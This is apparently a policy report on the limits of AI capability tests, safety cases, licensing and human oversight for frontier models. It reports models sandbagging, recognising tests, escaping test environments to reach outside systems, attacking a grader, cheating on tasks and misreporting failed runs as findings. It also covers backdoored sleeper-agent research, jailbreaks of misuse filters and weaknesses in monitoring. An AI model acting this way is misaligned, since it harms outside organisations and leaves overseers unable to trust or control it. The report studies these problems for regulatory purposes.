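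The result also goes out of date, because people keep finding better scaffolds after a model's release. OpenAI says it monitors new techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. A law that requires only one test before release leaves any reassessment to the company. For abilities that matter enough, the law could require a new test whenever elicitation improves substantially, but someone would have to decide what counts as substantial.

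A company that wants a low score can put little effort into elicitation. An outsider would find it hard to prove that this was deliberate, because the company can say it used its usual prompts.

### Tests that run out of room

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws. A full score on ExploitBench is more than enough to justify safeguards, but the test can't show whether the next model is slightly better at hacking or ten times better.

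METR's tests have the same problem. Most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

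*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, used new and harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with the seven months that Kwa and colleagues estimated for 2019 to 2025.

Keeping tests hard enough for new models is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost over a million dollars. If the tasks have to lengthen as fast as models' time horizons, the hours needed for the same number of tasks will rise about tenfold every year.

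METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement and have no answer a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models still have plenty of room to improve on such tasks, but experts have to score the results by hand. And if models can't yet design useful evaluations, people will have to keep building the harder tests.

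*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current pace. A legal threshold, such as duties for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, could tolerate an error of that size if lawmakers set it with some margin.

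The size of an increase is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the broader point that scores can rank models but don't show how much better one is than another. A ranking is enough for a regulator that only needs to know whether a new model is more capable than one already on the market, but a pacing agreement that limits the rate of progress also requires a measure of how much more capable the new model is.

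### Test scores and real work

Most automatic tests use tidy, self-contained tasks, but real work is usually messier. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although they were improving at about the same rate on both.

Epoch AI had six models attempt 11 tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say they graded the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported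 the failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but on real work Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. This is a small sample from one organisation, graded by its own staff, but the 17-point gap suggests that models with similar benchmark scores can perform quite differently on real work.

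*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of this gap could come from which people the models are compared with. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve METR's own software problems as the staff who maintained the code. METR's horizons are based on people new to the task, whereas company staff know their own projects well. The benchmark figures still overstate how much of an experienced employee's work a model can take over.

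A model that does poorly on real work can still help people do harm. An employer needs nearly every piece of work to be good, but a hacker can discard nine failed exploits and use the tenth. A person who misuses a model can also correct its mistakes. The most direct way to measure this kind of help is an *uplift trial*, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. In 2025, Anthropic ran one on a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. Small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. The trial measured the quality of written plans, and nobody can ethically test whether the plans would work.

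### Models that recognise a test

A test is also a poor guide if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from ordinary use. Given one example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people.

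Whether a model recognises a test matters most when testers want to know what it will choose to do. It matters less when they want to know what it can do, just as a student who knows they are taking an exam can still try their best and get a score that reflects their ability. But ability tests fail if the model does worse on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

In work published in December 2025, AISI studied sandbagging through a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions. The other team could not reliably identify which ones. Questioning the models failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Further training worked better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore full performance in the models that were underperforming. The same training sometimes improved models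 that had not been underperforming, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That flaw matters little to a regulator who only wants to know the most a model can do. A bigger limitation is that AISI had trained the models to underperform, and researchers don't know whether further training would restore full performance in a model that had learned to underperform on its own.

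Testers can also look for signs of underperformance in the reasoning a model writes down as it works. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating. This method works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

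### Containing the test

Good elicitation makes testing more dangerous, because to test a model's hacking ability, testers turn off its refusals and give it working tools. If the test environment is not fully isolated, that model can reach real computers.

AI models gained access to outside organisations' systems several times during tests in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's internal systems. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs, and TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the incidents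 involved six of them, or about one in 23,500.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected it to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real. A model's belief that it is in a test can therefore make the test more dangerous. Anthropic then ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

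AISI reported a separate incident on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In this case the testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

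Any law that requires tests for hacking ability therefore depends on containment. Ordinary security engineering can prevent a configuration mistake, for example by checking before each test that the model can't reach an outside address. The OpenAI case is harder to prevent, because the environment was isolated and the models found a way out that nobody knew about. Physically disconnecting the test computers would stop this, but outside evaluators usually reach a company's model over the internet. A law that brings in many new evaluators should set a containment standard for them as well.

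### What evaluators are allowed to see

Evaluators can do more with more access. Many outside tests use *query-only* access, in which the evaluator sends prompts and sees the answers.

| Access | What it allows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Showing that an ability is present; trying different prompts and scaffolds | Whether refusals or filters are lowering the score |
| Queries to a version without refusals, with its reasoning visible | Stronger elicitation; looking for cheating or deliberate underperformance | Whether further training would bring out more |
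| Weights, or permission to fine-tune | Training the model to do its best; studying its internal activity | Whether the training data included the test questions |
| Training records and staff | Checking for leaked test questions; seeing what the training rewarded | Whether the records are complete |

The AI Act gives the Commission a legal way to get much of this. Under Article 92, it can request access to a model through an ordinary programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Evaluators can also put questions to a company that won't give them direct access. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for METR's evaluation of GPT-5, and METR says the answers made it more confident in its results. This helps when a company cooperates, but a dishonest one could give false answers.

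Evaluators also have information to protect. METR keeps most of its tasks private because a model trained on them would get a misleadingly high score. When it tests an open-weight model, it has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no record of the queries.

Even when an outside evaluator has extensive access, the public may have little evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the central estimate, which is that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a confidence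 interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Other researchers can't check how METR weighed the redacted evidence, but a regulator with a legal right to see it in confidence could.

### Acting on imperfect tests

A bad test can give false reassurance, and a company can use a low score to defend a release. But imperfect tests have also led companies to add safeguards, so these weaknesses may not be a reason to keep laws from relying on capability tests at all. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters against help with biological weapons and tightened security around the weights. After tests that included the uplift trial, Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require these measures under its framework, but it could not rule this out. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, also without definitive evidence that the model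 had reached its threshold for biology.

Both companies treated doubt about what a model could do as a reason to act, so they did not have to prove that it lacked an ability. A law could do the same by requiring safeguards unless the developer can show that the model lacks the ability. The drawback is that more models would need safeguards as capabilities improve, including many that could not help an attacker. Regulators would then shift some of their attention from what a model can do to whether its safeguards work.

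Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations but that a fuller understanding would take much more work, according to Newsroom America.

### Which claims a test can support

On Ansari's maturity scale, the answer depends on what someone wants to claim from a test and whether the developer is cooperating:

| Claim | Cooperative developer | Developer that cheats |
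|---|---|---|
| The model has a given ability | Deployable | Deployable, if evaluators can query the released model |
| One model is more capable than another | Deployable for checkable tasks of up to about a day; near-term for longer ones | Near-term |
| The model lacks a given ability | Near-term for narrow, checkable tasks if evaluators can fine-tune the model; otherwise needs research | Needs research |
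| The score predicts harm in the real world | Needs research | Needs research |

Methods for containing a test are deployable against configuration mistakes but still need research against a model that can find unknown flaws. An uncooperative state can deny evaluators access to a model, so none of these ratings apply to that state until it grants access.

A company could also cheat by submitting one model for testing and releasing a slightly different one. Testers can expose a crude swap by querying the released model, but they may miss a small change to the weights that restores an ability the company suppressed for the test.

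## Can a regulator know that a model is safe enough to license?

A capability evaluation settles whether a model is safe enough to release only if it shows that the model is too weak to do serious harm, and companies can no longer show this for some of their best models. Even if an evaluation works perfectly and shows that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator still doesn't know whether to allow its release, because the model may reliably refuse such requests, the company's filters may catch them, and the weights may be secure against theft.

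*Licensing* means that a company needs official permission before it trains, uses or releases a model. *Pre-release approval* is permission for one model just before its launch. Under a *blocking power*, companies may go ahead unless the government stops them. A *prohibition* forbids something regardless of the evidence, either permanently or until some condition holds. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, an approval rule keeps it off the market, while a blocking power allows its release.

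### What officials would have to know

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Officials would have to do quite different things to carry them out.

| Principle | What officials would have to know |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | Whether the company's reasoning holds up |
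| Mandatory testing by government agencies or testers they license | What the model can do and how well its safeguards work |
| Embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee | Whether the company does what it says it does |
| A waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | Whether the model really is much stronger, and whether staff are using it early |
| Pacing: no training or release beyond set levels of capability without matching safety and security | How much safety is enough for each level |

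The waiting period is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better AI models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months.

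Amodei also wants the government to be able to block, through a defined administrative process, releases, training and internal use that pose an "unacceptable risk to the public", though someone would still have to define "unacceptable".

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, set a much higher bar for blocking a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove this in federal court. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court would owe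 no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and the department could never set a standard for what counts as a safe model. The department would therefore have to predict a particular kind of catastrophe from a model that few people had used, and strong enough evidence might not exist until something had already gone wrong.

Anthropic's draft bill turned the company's June policy framework into legislative language and left out newer ideas such as pacing, according to its head of federal affairs, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Amodei later conceded that the draft overrode too much state law, and said he had not read it. But he defended the role of the courts in a post translated in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He argued that agencies with unlimited power to block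 often become lenient because nothing forces them to work carefully, while agencies that must justify themselves to a court tend to be stricter. This may be true, but it only supports making agencies give reasons, not requiring proof of imminent catastrophe. A court could just as well review whether a company had met a published standard.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would license evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock expects they would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

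The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, relies mainly on prohibition. According to the sponsors' summary, it would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Common Dreams reports that the ban would also cover systems capable of subverting shutdown commands. Officials would have to show what a model could do after modification, which is the hardest kind of capability claim to rule out, though they would not have to judge anyone's safeguards. Deciding what counts as a broad range is also hard, because current models can prove famous theorems but still fail to meet an employer's standards on routine office work.

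The same bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. Someone would have to check that companies were complying from the start, but nobody would have to judge a model's safety until the pause was due to end, when the regulator would need to decide what evidence to accept in its reviews. An agency that has to issue licences before it has a standard will end up improvising one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of an OpenAI policy framework, describing its list of obligations as "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

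### How a safety case works

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and nuclear plant operators also write them. Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They distinguish four kinds of argument: that the model is unable to do harm, that outside controls would prevent it from doing harm, that it can be trusted although it is able to do harm, and that a trustworthy AI adviser says it is safe.

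A safety case starts with a claim precise enough to be judged true or false. "This model is safe" is too vague. A company might instead claim that offering the model through its own website for a year adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people. This claim specifies the harm, the probability, the setting and the period.

The company then breaks the claim into parts, one for each way it could fail. A user might get past the filters, the model might do something harmful on its own, or someone might steal the weights and run the model without any filters. If the company overlooks a possible failure, such as misuse by an employee with access to an unfiltered version, its conclusion could be wrong even if all its evidence is accurate.

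Each branch needs its own evidence. For the filters, this might be the results of paid attempts to break them. For the model's behaviour, it might be tests, audits and records of its training, and for the weights, the results of simulated break-ins.

Finally, the regulator looks for the largest source of risk, which a company's submission may neglect even if it covers the filters at length. Suppose the chance of a serious failure over the year is 1% for the filters, 1% for the model's own behaviour and 20% for theft. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80, or about 21.6%. Halving the risk from the filters lowers this to 21.2%, whereas halving the risk of theft lowers it to 11.8%.

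Suppose an attacker must get past both a filter and a separate monitoring system, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get through both. If the same trick fools both systems, the figure is closer to 10%, so a regulator would need evidence about how the failures overlap.

### What 3,000 trials without a failure prove

Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and its safeguards block every one. If the safeguards' true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the safeguards fail on no more than about 0.1% of attempts. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 1,000 failures.

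As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million such trials, which a company can afford if software writes the prompts and scores the answers.

The more serious problem is that attackers do not sample at random. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 3,000 random prompts would find none of these 74% of the time. An attacker whose software tries 30,000 prompts will find one about 95% of the time, and can then reuse and share it. The safeguards will fail nearly every time for anyone who has that prompt. Random trials are useful for estimating the risk of accidents, but a better measure of resistance to attack is how much skill, time and money it takes to find a method that works.

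### Misuse filters

A misuse filter is usually a second, smaller model that checks a user's prompts and the main model's answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The best-documented example is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025). In an early trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the filter refused too many harmless requests. An improved version was tested on 10,000 machine-written attacks. It cut their success rate from 86% without a filter to 4.4%, and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only about 0.38 percentage points. In a public demonstration, four people got through all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

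Even that small increase means about 3,800 more refusals per million harmless requests, some of them to biologists and security engineers doing legitimate work. A licence would have to limit such refusals, or companies could pass the test by blocking whole subjects.

AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But finding one for biological misuse took its experts about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The added time helps against an amateur who gives up after an hour, but much less against an organised group or someone who buys the method from an expert.

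Filters also have to improve as fast as the models behind them. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic has worked on filters for years but apparently does not consider its current ones good enough for its next models. None of this evidence applies to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

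### Whether good behaviour carries over

Filters are aimed at harmful users, but a regulator also needs to know the model's *dispositions*, meaning what it tends to do when it could cause harm. Developers shape these through *alignment training*, which rewards good behaviour or teaches the model from examples of it. Training covers a limited set of situations, and a licensed model will be used in many others.

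Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of training older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of quite different fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

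This shows that good behaviour can carry over, but not that it usually does. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face fit this description. According to Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), they attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

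The gap between the test score and the audits is the most useful finding for a regulator. Regulators could keep some tests secret, as METR does, change them often and give less weight to results that the company could have prepared for. These steps would improve the evidence, but a model that can detect tests could still behave well only during them.

### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity instead of its answers. If their methods worked well enough, an inspector could check whether a model was planning to deceive someone even if its behavior showed no sign of it.

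In one encouraging experiment from 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, but a simple *probe*, a formula that classifies a model's internal activity, predicted almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. However, the researchers had planted this flaw, and nobody knows how often such a probe would miss a bad disposition that arose by itself.

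Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a more realistic exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Interpretability tools helped, but so did searching the training data, so the exercise supports giving inspectors access at least as much as it supports using interpretability tools.

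Amodei admits that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside these models. Interpretability can therefore help confirm a suspected problem, but it can't yet show that a model has no undiscovered ones.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

If someone steals the weights, the filters no longer matter, and the thief can train away the model's refusals. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five security levels according to the attacker that a company could probably stop:

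| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers working alone or in small groups |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the leading cyber powers |
| 5 | The operations those states care about most |

RAND judged that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would take years of development and help from national security agencies.

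Some defences against theft of a model's weights are simple. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte. If the company limits unexplained outgoing traffic to 50 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 20 days to copy them over the network, which gives someone time to notice. But the model has to answer millions of customers, so the weights can't stay on disconnected machines. A limit on traffic also doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a hard drive.

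The protections that Anthropic introduced for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Lotz reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, and that Amodei said no incident or credible threat had prompted the delay. Attackers are also improving, because they can use AI models to find unknown software flaws.

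Security is in some ways the easiest branch for a regulator to check, because governments already inspect classified networks and hire teams to attack them. But as with capability tests, a failed attack proves little, because a foreign intelligence service may have better methods than the hired team.

### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

Amodei compares his proposals to the regulation of aviation and medicines, where officials also approve products without certainty. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She had no proof that it caused birth defects, but she refused to approve it because the manufacturer's evidence of safety was too weak, and she kept refusing until the harm became clear abroad. The law allowed her to refuse approval for lack of evidence. An AI regulator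 could refuse a license on the same grounds without solving any problem in computer science.

Approving a model is harder than rejecting one. In The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), Geoffrey Douglas objects that governments have decades of experience with crashes and drug reactions but almost certainly understand AI no better than the companies do. The difference shows in how regulators estimate risk. For large airliners, they require a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing this directly would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, so engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and use physical models to work out how the failures combine. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Nuclear engineers estimate the risk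 of a meltdown in much the same way, so they could assess reactors before many accidents had happened.

AI developers have no list of parts with known failure rates, and no theory that predicts how a network will behave on an unfamiliar input. Medicine is a better comparison, since doctors often use drugs whose mechanism they do not understand. But unlike a drug, a model may act differently because it is being tested, and some users search for inputs that make it dangerous.

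AI regulators do have some advantages. They can repeat a test a million times at little cost, and a company can withdraw a model from its own servers within minutes. A regulator could approve a model for a few vetted customers, watch what happens and then widen the licence, as drug trials move from small groups to larger ones. This works for failures that show up early and do limited damage, but not for a model that behaves well until it has enough access to cause a catastrophe.

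The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests that policymakers can encourage companies to develop and revise their risk management methods quickly, instead of setting detailed rules or waiting for those methods to mature. Lifland thinks the current state of the science makes contested judgement calls unavoidable, but he still supports a power to block because he trusts companies even less to weigh public risks against their own benefits. To slow development, he prefers limiting the compute that companies use for AI research, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. Checking such a limit from outside the company is a separate problem.

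A licence could also do harm if a company used it to avoid liability. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for failing to take reasonable care even when they have complied with the law, and Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Companies would then still have a reason to look for dangers that the regulator missed.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators avoid part of the problem because much of their work is establishing facts about the company. They can find out whether staff turned off a filter, whether training rewarded cheating and whether managers overruled a safety team. In his September essay, Amodei described them as outside staff, for instance from METR, who would check that the company kept its commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

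Evaluators with access to a company's records could catch things that a test before release would miss. At Anthropic, they could have run a separate search for break-ins and might have found the January 2026 case that the company at first missed. They can also examine a model while the company is still training it or using it internally.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the AI industry can't be trusted to police itself. He adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Even those penalties are sometimes not enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, according to the Federal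 Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems but had not forced it to fix them.

Amodei's November principles would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which partly answers Karpf. The law would also have to let evaluators report to the regulator without the company's consent, and stop the company from choosing or dismissing them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), proposes a scale of assurance levels for audits, from time-limited checks of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. An audit that relies on documents the company selects is near the bottom of that scale.

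If a company's researchers can't tell whether a model would behave well in a new situation because nobody knows how to measure that, outside evaluators with the same access usually can't tell either.

### How ready each kind of evidence is

A regulator could already refuse licences to companies that lack specified filters, security measures and independent evaluators, but it could not yet certify that the risk of catastrophe from a highly capable model is below a stated level. The ratings below apply Ansari's maturity scale to the evidence described above.

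| Evidence | Adversary | Maturity level |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | Casual users | Deployable |
| Misuse filters | Skilled users who keep trying | Needs research |
| Alignment training, as proof that a model will behave well in new situations | None; the company cooperates | Needs research |
| Interpretability, to find a suspected flaw | None; the company cooperates | Near-term |
| Interpretability, to show that no serious flaw exists | None; the company cooperates | Needs research |
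| Security of weights | Most criminals | Deployable |
| Security of weights | A state that makes the theft a priority | Needs research |
| Embedded evaluators, to check a company's practices | None; the company cooperates | Deployable |
| Embedded evaluators, to check a company's practices | A company that hides information | Near-term, if the law gives them access and penalties back them up |

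## Can people keep watch over an AI system in use, and stop it?

If nobody can show before release that a highly capable model is safe, people have to watch it in use and stop it when something goes wrong. Governments have promised such oversight. The EU AI Act's human oversight rule, published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, this one applies from December 2027 at the earliest.

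On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen earlier that month. By China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither side put this in writing after the talks (Voice of America, November 2026).

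The day before Burnham's appeal, the leaders of AISI warned him in a letter that there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, as Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports. Human control therefore depends on catching a model when it does something else. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. Its staff need to be able to do four things:

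- See what the agent does, such as which accounts it pays.
- Understand why, for instance whether it paid a new supplier because of a forged invoice.
- Notice trouble in time, before the money has gone.
- Stop the agent without leaving the accounts in a mess.

Article 14 covers all four to some degree, but it requires developers to build oversight measures into a system only "when technically feasible". Otherwise, developers can specify measures for the company using the system to carry out.

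### Watching what the agent does

An agent acts by sending commands, known as *tool calls*, to other programs. A call might open a file or send a payment. The software that passes these calls on, called the scaffold, can record each one and hold it until a monitor has checked it. The monitor can be a list of forbidden commands, a second AI model or a person. Monitoring actions doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing.

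Its main weakness is that harmful plans can consist of ordinary steps. An agent that prepares invoices has good reason to copy a customer file, and the copying looks the same even if the agent is about to send the file to a stranger.

The overseer also has to trust the record of what an agent did. Ansari found that Anthropic and Google already cryptographically sign parts of this record, which lets them detect later changes, but the signatures are designed for the provider's own checks. A regulator who wants independent proof would need a further specification that no provider has adopted.

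### Reading what the model writes to itself

Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer or act. A monitor can read this text, called a *chain of thought*, along with the model's actions. In an experiment on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, a weaker model, GPT-4o, was far more effective at catching cheating on programming tasks when it read the chain of thought than when it checked only actions and outputs.

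Readable reasoning has mattered so much because overseers increasingly have to supervise systems that are better than they are at the task. A person who couldn't find the flaw in a thousand lines of code can still understand a sentence in which the model plans to fake the test results, and that sentence appears before the model acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Vlad Mikulik and colleagues, recommends investing in this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods. It also warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and that developers could easily lose it through their design choices.

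A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, does not always show how it reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to answer A on new questions, and wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern. An overseer can therefore treat an open statement of misbehaviour in the chain of thought as strong evidence of a problem, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that there is no problem.

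Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in December 2026 that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

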